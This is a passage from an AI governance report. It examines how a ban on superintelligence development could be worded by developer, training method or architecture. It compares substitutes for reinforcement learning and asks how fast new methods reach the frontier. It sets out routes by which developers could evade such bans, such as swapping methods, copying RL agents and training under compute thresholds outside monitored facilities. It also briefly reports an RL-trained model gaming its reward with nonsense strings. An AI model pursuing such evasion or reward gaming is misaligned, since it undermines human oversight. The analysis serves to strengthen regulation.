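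A ban would still need a second step, such as government approval for each major training run. Inspectors who already knew the company could consider the method, the computing budget and early test results together. They could also follow a project from its first experiments instead of waiting for a finished model to cross a threshold.

A ban defined by developer has a serious weakness if a new method is cheap. Suppose a project costs $3 billion today and its cost falls by two-thirds each year, the same rate at which Scher and colleagues estimate that the required computation falls. The project would cost $1 billion after one year and about $110 million after three. A company well below Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold could then build what only a very large company can build now.

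That matters less if the aim is to supervise the frontier, since the largest spenders will probably have moved further ahead by then. But it matters a great deal for a ban on superintelligence, because a system able to overpower humanity would be just as dangerous if a stronger one existed. Legislators could lower the spending threshold each year to keep pace, but the rule would eventually cover university laboratories and small start-ups, which entity-based regulation is supposed to spare. They could also add a capability-defined ban that applied to everyone. A small company outside the supervision system would then break the law by building a superintelligence, but no inspector would be there to notice the work under way.

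## Whether a banned training method can be replaced by another

A ban on a training method stops a dangerous project only if the developer can't get the same result another way. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the best test case, because frontier developers rely on it heavily and researchers have compared it directly with several substitutes. The ban's wording determines how many of those substitutes it would also stop. A legislature could forbid a family of techniques ("reinforcement learning"), a procedure ("optimisation against a reward") or a purpose ("training for long-run goals").

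### Copying successful attempts

The closest substitute for reinforcement learning (RL) is to let a model attempt a task many times, throw away the failures, and train it to imitate the successes. In one situation, this is the same calculation as RL.

Suppose every attempt scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Write p(τ) for the probability that the model makes a particular attempt τ, and R(τ) for the attempt's score. The model's success rate is then the sum of p(τ)R(τ) over all possible attempts. The simplest form of RL, the basic policy gradient, changes the weights in the direction that raises the success rate fastest:

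∇(success rate) = Σ p(τ) · R(τ) · ∇log p(τ)

The symbol ∇ is the direction of steepest increase, so ∇log p(τ) is the change in the weights that most increases the probability of attempt τ. Multiplying by R(τ) removes failed attempts, which score 0, and multiplying by p(τ) gives common attempts more influence than rare ones. Nobody can list every possible attempt, so the developer samples N of them and averages R(τ) · ∇log p(τ) over the sample.

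Imitation is ordinary supervised training that raises the average of log p(τ) over the S successful attempts, so its update is the average of ∇log p(τ) over those attempts. RL adds up the same S terms but divides by the number of all attempts, N, instead of S, so the two updates point in the same direction and differ only in length. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that, in general, the imitation update equals the policy gradient divided by the success rate.

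For example, a model might solve a problem by method A or method B, choosing A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), where w is a single weight. At w = 0 it picks each method half the time, and the gradient ∇log p is +0.5 for an attempt with A and −0.5 for an attempt with B. The model makes ten attempts, five with each method. Three succeed, two with A and one with B, and their gradients add up to 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. RL divides this sum by the ten attempts and gets 0.05, while imitation divides it by the three successes and gets about 0.167. If the developer uses a step size of 1 for RL and 0.3 for imitation, w rises by 0.05 either way, and the model now picks A about 51% of the time. The two models are identical, so nobody could tell from the weights which training method the developer had used.

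The equality holds only while the attempts come from the current model. After the first step, the ten attempts belong to an older version, and basic RL would need new ones. If the developer keeps imitating the old successes, the model will learn to pick A two-thirds of the time, because A produced two of the three successes, and then stop improving. If A really works 40% of the time and B 20%, this raises the success rate from 30% to 33%, whereas always picking A would give 40%. The developer can close most of the gap by repeatedly collecting new attempts from the latest model and imitating the successes. On average, the model would pick A 80% of the time after one more round and 89% after two.

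Imitation is much slower when the options are nearly equal. In one of Russo's examples, one option succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. A full round of imitation raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the available gain. The model would need about 230 rounds to pick the better option 99% of the time. However, Russo proves that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate, so when the method fails, the model hardly changes.

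The RL methods developers use differ from the simple formula. GRPO, for example, measures each score against the average of its group. With three successes in ten attempts, a success counts for +1.53 and a failure for −0.65, so the model also learns from the seven failures. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) argues that training on correct answers alone still approximates the policy gradient, assuming that a wrong answer differs from a right one only at particular steps.

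Many goals also lack a clear line between success and failure. To train a business agent this way, a developer would have to decide how much profit counts as success. Russo warns that a very high threshold favours options with volatile results because they sometimes exceed it by luck, so the agent might learn to gamble.

A ban on "reinforcement learning" would leave the legal status of this method unclear, because researchers use the labels "reinforcement learning" and "supervised learning" for such methods. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) presents a related method, built from standard supervised learning, as a "reinforcement learning algorithm". The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls methods of this kind "reinforcement learning via supervised learning". A company could just as truthfully call the work supervised fine-tuning, which language-model developers do routinely.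 The term "optimisation against a reward" fits the method better, although the law should specify that choosing training data by its score counts as optimisation.

### Learning from preferences without a reward model

RL from human preferences normally has two stages. The developer first trains a separate reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then uses RL to train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty limits how far the main model moves from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces both stages with supervised training.

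DPO relies on an exact formula for the model that RL is trying to reach. If the aim is to maximise the reward minus β times the drift, then the best possible model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives that answer. The reward is r(x, y), and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1. The best model starts from the reference model's probabilities and increases them for answers with high rewards, more strongly when β is small. Suppose the reference model gives two answers with a probability of 50% each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The exponentials are e² ≈ 7.39 and e⁰ = 1, so the best model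 gives the better answer 7.39/8.39, or 88%, of the time.

The formula also works backwards. Anyone who knows both models' probabilities can recover the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

A language model has far too many possible answers for anyone to calculate Z(x). But Z(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when the developer subtracts one answer's reward from another's. In the example, 0.5 × log(0.88/0.12) gives the original difference of 1.

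That difference is enough because the usual model of human choice puts the chance that people prefer one answer to another at 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the difference between the two answers' rewards. DPO writes d in terms of the probabilities that the main model gives to the two answers, then adjusts that model's weights to make people's recorded choices as likely as possible. The developer needs a file of compared answers but no reward model, and the main model generates no new answers during training.

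*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method (DPO), describes it as working "without reinforcement learning" and reports results similar to or better than those of existing RL methods. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, treats it as close to supervised learning. A ban on "reinforcement learning" would therefore probably miss it. Whether a ban on "optimisation against a reward" would cover it is arguable. The developer never calculates a reward, but the procedure implicitly maximises one, and a prosecutor could cite the original paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Whether DPO counts as "training for long-run goals" depends on what people compared to produce the training data, which might be two replies to a customer or two five-year business plans.

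DPO's main weakness as a substitute is that a model learning from stored comparisons cannot discover a strategy by trying it. A developer could get round this by running an agent twice on each task, marking the more profitable run as preferred, and repeating this after every round of training. This would restore trial and error, but the training step would still be supervised. The original DPO paper also left open how well the method generalises to unfamiliar cases and whether it can over-optimise its implied reward.

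### Scoring random variants of a model

Evolution strategies are a more radical substitute because they don't use backpropagation, which RL, DPO and ordinary supervised training all normally depend on. Each update multiplies the random noise added to each variant's weights by that variant's normalised score, averages the results, and moves the model's weights by that average times the step size α.

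Suppose a model has one weight. One variant has noise of +1 and a normalised score of +1, and another has noise of −1 and a score of −1. Multiplying noise by score gives +1 for each variant, so the average is +1 and the weight rises by α. This update doesn't require calculating how the weight affects the model's answers.

The same reasoning works for billions of weights. Write J(θ) for the expected score of a model with weights θ, ε for a variant's random noise and s for the size of the noise. For small s, a variant's score is approximately

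J(θ + sε) ≈ J(θ) + s ε·∇J

Multiplying this by ε and averaging over many random draws reduces the J(θ) part to zero, because the noise is negative as often as it is positive. The other part averages to s∇J, because each weight's noise is independent of the others' and its square averages 1. Dividing by s leaves ∇J, the direction that RL also estimates.

Backpropagation finds this direction by calculating backwards through every layer, which requires keeping many intermediate results in memory. Evolution strategies need only the scores. Qiu and colleagues do not store the noise either, because they can regenerate it from a random seed.

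Several groups have compared evolution strategies with RL on language models. Qiu and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, used the same puzzle with EGGROLL, a faster version of the method. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, added mathematics, chemistry and other subjects. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, trained agents that work over many turns, including one that fills in a Sudoku grid one cell at a time.

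| Work | Model | Task | Best RL result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Countdown | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Sarkar and colleagues | RWKV-7, 1.5 billion | Countdown | 23% | 35% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | Mathematics | 68.8% | 74.0% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | Chemistry | 74.9% | 76.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 4 billion | Sudoku, 5 empty cells | 90.6% | 89.6% |
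| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 4 billion | Sudoku, 10 empty cells | 67.7% | 62.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 4 billion | Sudoku, 15 empty cells | 40.6% | 53.1% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 4 billion | AIME 2026 mathematics contest, with tools | 58.3% | 70.8% |

Qiu and colleagues tested seven models, and evolution strategies outperformed RL on all of them. The average gain was 36.4 percentage points, compared with about 21 for GRPO and 18 for PPO, both common RL methods. The researchers tuned RL separately for each model but used the same settings for evolution strategies throughout. On the smallest model, which started at 0.1%, no RL method exceeded 0.5%, while evolution strategies reached 14.4%.

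The Sudoku results matter most for a ban aimed at long-term agents. RL did better on the shorter puzzles, and evolution strategies did better on the longest. Zheng and colleagues explain that RL has to spread one final score over every decision in an attempt, so the noise in its estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of decisions. Evolution strategies make one random change to the weights for the whole attempt and credit the score to that change. The test used only 32 puzzles of each length, so the 12.5-point lead on the longest ones amounts to four puzzles. If the pattern holds, RL will be easiest to replace in long-term agents, which worry the ban's supporters most.

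The substitute can also use less time and memory. On the longest puzzles, it took 9.4 hours on four chips and needed 8.4 gigabytes of memory, compared with 19 hours and 58.9 gigabytes for GRPO. Zheng and colleagues also used four chips to train a 27-billion-parameter web-browsing agent, for which they considered full RL impractical. Its success rate rose from 29.5% to 36.2%.

However, *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that standard evolution strategies often need substantial computing time. Pre-training with them takes much more. Sarkar and colleagues trained a tiny language model from scratch with about a million variants per step. It beat a similar transformer trained in the conventional way, but took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. Evolution strategies are therefore a realistic replacement for RL after pre-training, but not yet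 for the self-supervised learning used in pre-training.

The method is improving quickly. In September 2026, Kaya and Hashemi changed EGGROLL so that it needs one test per random direction instead of two. After about 29 hours of training, a model with 14 billion parameters scored 52.8% on a set of mathematics problems, up from 44.7% with the original version in about the same time. Kaya and Hashemi did not compare either version with RL.

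A more serious drawback of evolution strategies is forgetting. Hoy and colleagues used them to train a model on four tasks in turn, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%. The same model trained with GRPO finished at 78.3%. Evolution strategies moved the weights about 90 to 110 times as far as GRPO did, mostly in directions unrelated to the tasks. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) measured a difference of about a thousandfold in how far the weights moved and described forgetting as an obstacle to widespread use.

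Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, reply that most of this movement has little effect and that the forgetting in earlier experiments probably came from overfitting small training sets. But in October, *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (2026) reported that a model learned an online shopping task well but got worse at other things. Forgetting is a problem for a company that sells a general assistant, but less so for somebody who only wants an agent to make money.

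Ba and colleagues also found that GRPO improved the first answer more, on average, while evolution strategies made it more likely that at least one of 16 or 32 answers was right. That advantage of evolution strategies is useful when a program can check the answers, but not when an agent gets only one chance. The direct comparisons with RL only cover models of up to about 8 billion parameters, which are much smaller than frontier models. Ba and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both found evidence that larger models need fewer variants, which would help evolution strategies scale up.

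A ban on RL might still do some good if the substitute were safer. Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give short answers and found that GRPO, an RL method, sometimes led it to produce short strings of nonsense symbols, which scored well. This never happened with evolution strategies, and it stopped with GRPO once the penalty for drifting from the original model was high enough. The researchers suggest that evolution strategies are less prone to this problem because a change has to score well across many slightly different models. This is weak evidence about an agent with a bank account, which could find many more ways to score well without doing what was intended.

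Researchers who work on evolution strategies disagree on whether the method counts as RL. Qiu and colleagues' subtitle is "LLM Fine-Tuning Beyond Reinforcement Learning", whereas Sarkar and colleagues report some of their experiments under the heading "Reinforcement Learning Tasks". A ban on "optimisation against a reward" would cover the method either way, because the reward appears in its update rule.

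### Changing only the prompt

A developer can also improve a model's prompt without changing its weights. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) automates this with an evolutionary search. GEPA runs a system on a few tasks, then has a language model read what happened, including any error messages, and rewrite part of the prompt to fix what went wrong. If the new prompt scores better on those tasks, GEPA adds it to a pool. It then picks the next prompt to improve from those that do best on at least one task, so that a single early success does not dominate the search.

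On six tasks with Qwen3 8B, an open model, the average score rose from 45.2% to 54.9% with GEPA and to 48.9% with GRPO. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, while GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100. The biggest difference was on questions that require facts from several documents, where GEPA scored 62.3% and GRPO 43.3%. GRPO did better on hard contest mathematics, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%.

GEPA doesn't need access to a model's weights, so Agrawal and colleagues could also use it on GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed OpenAI model, and raise its average score from 53.0% to 65.2%. Prompts that GEPA had developed with the smaller Qwen model raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score to 62.0% without further changes. People could therefore share such improvements as ordinary text even under a ban on further training.

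Later results are more mixed. Zheng and colleagues tried Trace2Skill, which turns records of an agent's attempts into written advice. It raised the success rate of their 27-billion-parameter web agent from 29.5% to 33.9%, about two-thirds of the gain from evolution strategies. It also helped a smaller model answer questions about scanned documents, but lowered that model's score on the AIME contest from 55.8% to 50.8%, while evolution strategies raised it to 70.8%. Zheng and colleagues argue that a better prompt can only bring out behaviour the fixed model is already capable of. That restricts a weak model more than a frontier model already trained with a lot of RL.

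A ban on "reinforcement learning" or "training for long-run goals" would not normally cover a search for better prompts, such as GEPA, because nobody trains the model. A ban on "optimisation against a reward" could cover it, because GEPA keeps the prompts that score higher. But that wording would also cover an engineer who tries ten versions of a customer-service prompt and keeps the one with the fewest complaints.

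### Copying an agent that someone else trained

The last substitute moves the RL to another developer. Someone who can observe an agent trained with RL can record what it does and train a new model to do the same. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), which concerns agents that play the strategy game StarCraft II, gives the usual formula for this kind of imitation:

L = −Σ log μ(aₜ|sₜ)

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action in the recording, and μ(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the new model gives to that action. Training reduces L. For three recorded actions, L falls from about 2.08 to about 0.32 when the probability the model gives each one rises from 50% to 90%. The formula contains no reward, and it's the same whether the recording shows a person or an RL agent. *AlphaStar Unplugged* compares the procedure to training a language model.

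A developer can copy a model more effectively with access to the probabilities it gives to each possible next token. In on-policy distillation, which Zheng and colleagues describe briefly, a new model learns from a stronger model's probabilities. These provide much more information than a single score at the end of a long task, but the method requires a stronger model to learn from.

That requirement also limits this substitute. If every country enforced a ban on RL, nobody could train new agents to copy, although existing agents would remain available. If only some countries enforced it, a company in one of them could copy an agent trained in a country that didn't. Imitation alone would not normally take the copy far beyond the original, but the company could then improve the copy by training it on its own successes. The quality of the recordings also matters. *AlphaStar Unplugged* found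 that using only the best games left fewer examples and made the agent worse at handling new situations, so it trained the agent on all the games first and then on the best ones.

Cohen proposed an exemption for systems that imitate people, but a law that exempted anything "trained by imitation" would also exempt a system trained to copy a profit-seeking RL agent. It is uncertain how much of the agent's apparent goal the copy would pursue in unfamiliar situations, but it would at least have learned to act like the agent in familiar ones.

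None of the three wordings clearly covers the copy. Its developer runs no RL, calculates no reward, and can say that the purpose of the training was accurate prediction. Legislators could also ban training on the outputs of any system made by a forbidden method. But most frontier chatbots were trained with RL, and people have posted huge amounts of chatbot-written text online. A small firm that trained a spam filter on labels from a chatbot would break such a law, and so might anyone who trained a language model on recent web pages.

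### Which wordings survive

| Wording | What would or might escape | Harmless work it would also stop |
|---|---|---|
| "Reinforcement learning" | DPO, prompt searches and copied agents; imitation of successes and evolution strategies are open to dispute | A student's game-playing network; RL that makes an assistant more polite |
| "Optimisation against a reward" | Copied agents; DPO is open to dispute; prompt searches if the law covers only changes to weights | A robot that practises a task and learns from its successes; routine testing of prompts, if the law covers them |
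| "Training for long-run goals" | Prompt searches, copied agents, and agents trained on short jobs that a scaffold joins into long ones | A system that learns to schedule bridge repairs over 20 years |

A ban on "reinforcement learning" (RL) would be the easiest to get around. Developers would lose familiar tools but could still use several others, some of which already match RL on small models.

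A ban on "optimisation against a reward" would cover many more of the substitutes, but its scope is hard to limit. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) describes a robot system that made 20 attempts in each of 20 rounds and retrained after every round on all its successes so far. The wording would forbid this work, although legislators would be unlikely to have 400 attempts at a robot task in mind.

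A ban on training with a "reward" could cover all machine learning, because all of it improves some score. In the self-supervised learning behind every language model, the score is how well the model predicts the next token. Unless legislators want to ban all machine learning, they have to exempt training that only predicts recorded data. But that exemption would also cover training a model to copy an RL agent, or to imitate its own successes once someone has selected them. A narrower exemption could rule out the second method by excluding data chosen by score, but inspectors would then have to find out where the data came from as well as how the developer used it.

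"Training for long-run goals" works best as a definition when a developer switches from RL to evolution strategies or DPO, because the task of running a simulated business for years has a long-run goal whichever procedure updates the weights. It would also exempt most chatbots, robots and game-playing networks. However, inspectors would have to study the tasks and the scoring as well as the training code, and the definition doesn't specify how long "long" is. Cohen and colleagues' definition of a long-term planning agent doesn't specify this either, but it could also cover a copied agent, because it does not depend on training.

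Adding a compute threshold would spare small projects, but it could also exempt dangerous uses of substitute methods. Zheng and colleagues' longest Sudoku run used about 9.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly a thousandth of the level below which the MIRI agreement would require no permission. A Sudoku agent is harmless, and a frontier-sized agent would need far more computation. But most of a model's ability comes from its earlier training, so a threshold that counts only the latest stage could miss a developer who uses little computation to add a dangerous goal to a powerful base model. Counting the base model's training as well would close that gap, but developers would then need permission for every small adjustment to a large model, including those that make it safer.

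## How soon new kinds of AI reach the frontier

The substitutes for reinforcement learning (RL) are all known methods, so careful drafters could name them in a ban, but they could not name methods that do not exist yet. Regulators could still keep the ban current if they had time to amend it between a new method's first publication and its first use in a leading system. In the past, that interval has ranged from one year to more than seven.

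### Five arrivals and two methods still waiting

In this record, a leading system is one that ranked among the best general-purpose models of its day.

| Method | First published | First leading system | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | OpenAI's GPT, June 2018 | 1.0 |
| RL on checkable answers | July 2022 (CodeRL, which learned from program tests) | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | 2.2 |
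| Learning from human feedback | June 2017 | OpenAI's InstructGPT, January 2022 | 4.6 |
| Linear attention, in a hybrid | June 2020 | MiniMax-01, an open model, January 2025 | 4.6 |
| Mixture of experts | January 2017 | Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | 7.1 |
| State-space layers (Mamba) | December 2023 | None among the top open models by September 2026 | More than 2.8 |
| Text diffusion | July 2021 | None known by December 2026 | More than 5.4 |

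Linear attention and state-space layers both replace part of the transformer's attention mechanism. Ordinary attention keeps a record of every earlier token and searches it, so long texts require a lot of computation. The replacements keep a compressed summary instead, which takes less computation but means the model can no longer look up individual earlier tokens (Tan, Shen and colleagues, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, 2026). A hybrid model combines ordinary attention layers with these replacements. A text diffusion model starts with a block of noise or blanks and refines the whole block over several passes, whereas an ordinary model writes one token at a time.

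The median of the five completed lags is 4.6 years, but that is only five cases, and the dates involve judgement. Researchers described mixtures of experts in 1991, and counting from then would make that lag 33 years. Learning from human feedback began with simulated robots and video games, and counting from its first use on language models in 2019 would shorten its lag to 2.3 years. The list also includes only methods now known to be important, and omits thousands of others that never reached the frontier.

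Regulators can still use the record to estimate roughly how often they should review a list of methods. If they review it every N years and a new method takes L years to reach a leading system, the chance that a review falls within those L years is L/N, or 1 if L is greater than N. This assumes that the method is equally likely to appear at any point between reviews. With annual reviews, regulators would have had a chance to act on all five methods, though only just for the transformer. With reviews every three years, they would on average have missed about one of the five, and with reviews every five years, one or two.

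The transformer was by far the most important of the five methods, and also the one that reviews would most likely have missed, because it reached the frontier fastest. A review every three years would have had only a one-in-three chance of falling in time, and a review every five years a one-in-five chance.

A timely review helps only if officials recognise which new methods matter. In late 2017 the transformer was a new design for machine translation, one of many architectures published that year. Officials who follow the published research also get no warning if a company keeps a new design secret until release.

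### The transformer's long run

A legislator could reasonably reply that architectures rarely change. The transformer is nine years old, and *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still describes transformers that write one token at a time as the dominant way to model language. Dieleman's *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026) also notes that modern language models mostly write this way. All eleven high-performing open models that Tan and colleagues compared in September 2026 keep some form of attention that can look up earlier tokens.

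But the transformer has remained dominant partly because developers have combined it with rival designs. Tan and colleagues classified 58 documented models by the kinds of attention and memory they use. Hybrids made up none of the 6 models from 2022 and 2023, 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 of the 27 from the first nine months of 2026. Their definition of a hybrid is broad and includes models that mix two kinds of ordinary attention. Even so, five of the eleven top open models, including the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, use a form of linear attention in about three-quarters of their layers.

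A ban on "transformers" would therefore need to specify how much attention makes a model a transformer. A law that covered only models with attention in every layer would miss Kimi K3. If the law instead covered any model with at least one attention layer, a developer might look for a design with none. Developers also don't move steadily in one direction. MiniMax adopted a hybrid with linear attention, returned to full attention, and then moved to a mix of full attention and sparse attention, in which the model processes each token using only some of the earlier ones. The leading closed models may use different designs, but their developers publish little about their architecture.

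New variants of a method also reach the frontier faster than new families of methods. In October 2025, Moonshot published the kind of linear attention that Kimi K3 uses, and it released the model nine months later. Linear attention in general took 4.6 years to reach a leading system. A list of methods could therefore stay accurate for years if its entries were broad, but it might be out of date within months if it named each variant.

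Training methods have changed more often than architectures. Since 2017, developers have added learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and then training inside agent loops. MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress, which includes post-training, is 16-fold to 60-fold a year, while the older threefold estimate covers only pre-training. The gap is one sign of how quickly training methods change. A ban that names a training method will probably need amending sooner than one that names an architecture.

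### A few large changes

Averages also hide how uneven progress is. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions had reduced the computation needed to train language models. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced, at several sizes and compared the computation each needed to predict text equally well.

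The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest accuracy target, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extending these trends, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the LSTM would need about 77 times as much computation at the scale of 2017 and 352 times as much at the scale of 2023. The second large change came in 2022, when researchers found that developers had been making models too big for the amount of data they trained on. Correcting this made training 3.7 times as efficient. All the other improvements the study counted made it 2.6 times as efficient, and the three together made it about 3,360 times as efficient.

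Because such gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues measure each one's share on a logarithmic scale. The switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and the two large changes together account for 88%. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) had put the transformer's share much lower, at around 20%, equivalent by their estimate to nearly two years of normal progress. The 72% figure relies on a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. The study by Gundlach and colleagues also ends in 2023, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models.

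If Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, a regulator might review a list for years without missing anything important, then miss nearly everything at once. Small experiments would give little warning, because an invention whose benefits grow with scale can look unremarkable in them. Gundlach and colleagues add that some algorithms might even do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale.

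The same finding makes compute limits more attractive. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that capping the size of training runs would also slow progress in algorithms, which would reduce the need for the research restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose. If computation kept growing, a good algorithm would become harder to hide. Forethought suggests that if nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built version would obviously have beaten an LSTM. Such a clear advantage would help regulators recognise a new method, but it would also help competitors do so.

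Mixture of experts may be another method whose gains grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies that found gains of about 7 and 20 times, which kept growing with scale. That growth might help explain why the method took seven years to reach a leading model. Small models seem to benefit less from RL on checkable answers, but how much that method depends on scale is still uncertain.

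### Converting a model instead of starting again

Adopting a new architecture used to require training a new model from scratch. Developers can now often convert an existing model instead, which removes much of the cost and probably some of the delay.

Earlier studies found that a text diffusion model trained from scratch needed 16 to 23 times as much computation as an ordinary language model to predict text equally well. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that the true figure is far lower. Google avoided most of the computation of training from scratch anyway by fine-tuning Gemma 4, an ordinary language model with 25.2 billion parameters, to refine blocks of 256 tokens at once. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) reports that this took less than 10% as many tokens as Google had used to train the original.

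The converted model, DiffusionGemma, writes about 1,500 tokens a second on one H100 chip. *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) advertises text generation up to four times as fast as before. The model can still reason at length and handle images, and it can still write one token at a time, only slightly worse than before. Google calls it experimental, and it is much smaller than a frontier model. But if the same procedure works at the frontier, a single release could take text diffusion from a minor method to one used in a leading system.

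Developers also convert transformers into hybrids. In one approach that Tan and colleagues describe, they train a less compute-intensive layer to reproduce the internal numbers of the attention layer it will replace. They then test which of the model's attention layers matter most to its performance, keep those, replace the rest, and fine-tune the resulting hybrid.

Developers can train a model legally and later convert it into a kind that the ban's drafters never considered. If the ban exempts existing models, it would have to specify whether a converted model still counts as an existing one.

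### Candidates for escape

Neurosymbolic systems come closest to the frontier, at least in mathematics. A language model proposes steps of a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a checking program rejects any invalid step, so the system can search through many attempts and learn from those that succeed. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a system of this kind from the company Harmonic solved five of the six problems with proofs checked in Lean. General models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which wrote their proofs in ordinary language, also solved five.

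This approach has limits as a way around a ban. The part that proposes proofs is usually a transformer trained with RL, so a ban on either transformers or RL would still apply. A checker also works only where someone can state the goal formally, so no program can verify, for example, a plan to run a profitable business for ten years.

Small recurrent reasoning models are further from today's methods. Samsung's Tiny Recursive Model, published in October 2025, has only 7 million parameters. It writes a draft answer, then repeatedly passes it through the same network to correct it. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, two sets of visual puzzles, higher than many large language models of the time. Frontier models have since done much better on both. The small model also learns only one family of puzzles at a time and cannot hold a conversation, so it is far from a general system. It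 matters for regulation because training it takes so little computation that no proposed threshold would apply.

Brain-inspired models are mostly less unusual than the name suggests. SpikingBrain1.0 has spiking units that imitate how neurons signal and can save energy, but its developers made it by training existing language models on about 150 billion more tokens, and most of its abilities still came from learning to predict text. They reported that it performed about as well as similar open transformers but was more efficient, producing the first word of its reply to a 4-million-token text more than 100 times sooner.

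World models learn, often from video, to predict what will happen next, and an agent can use the predictions to compare possible actions. After training on more than a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings, Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) could plan simple movements for robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, has left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs. David Silver, who led work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn mainly from their own experience.

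Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 (2025) combines the two ideas. It learned a simulation of the video game Minecraft from recordings, then practised inside the simulation with RL. It learned to find diamonds, which takes a long series of steps, without playing the real game during training. Such results are still far from general-purpose work, but they are more relevant to a ban than the puzzle solvers, because a system that compares plans by their predicted results is close to what Cohen and colleagues call a long-term planning agent. Their definition would cover such a system if its plans were long enough, whereas a ban on transformers or language models might not.

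### Byrnes's warning

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks all such comparisons with the frontier could mislead. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expects that large language models will never become superintelligent, however much developers train them. He expects someone to discover how the brain learns and build a system that works the same way. Superintelligence could then follow with very little computation, effort or warning.

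Byrnes regards the human cortex as a fairly uniform learning algorithm repeated about 100 million times. He argues that the algorithm can't be very complicated, because the instructions for building a brain must fit in the genome. Yet humans went from farming to computers and rockets with the same brain design. He concludes that a powerful and fairly simple way of learning exists and that nobody has found it yet.

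Byrnes guesses that a system with human-level ability and speed could learn everything from scratch on one gaming chip, with a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4, from that period, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new system would need around 2 × 10²². That is only twice the MIRI agreement's threshold of 10²², below which no permission is required. Byrnes thinks researchers would in practice use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks. At 40% of the chips' top speed, this comes to about 5 × 10²¹ operations, which is half the threshold, and the cluster would be small enough to stay outside monitored facilities.

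Warning time would also be short. Byrnes expects the new approach to go from looking irrelevant to superintelligence with 0 to 30 person-years of research, over at most about two years. Language models became useful quickly because they imitate human writing. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, so most of the difficulty would come before it did anything impressive. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games without human examples. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that takes little more.

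Under these assumptions, tens of thousands of people or groups could build a superintelligence, and watching data centres would help only slightly. Reviewing a list of methods would not help much either, because the decisive method might be public for years without anyone outside a small field thinking it important, and then become dangerous between two annual reviews.

### Replies to Byrnes

In a reply posted under the essay, Ryan Greenblatt argues that weaker versions of the new approach would come first. Researchers would not find the most efficient form immediately, but they could make up for this with large computers. He therefore expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Developers might also combine the new method with language models,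 which would make its arrival more gradual.

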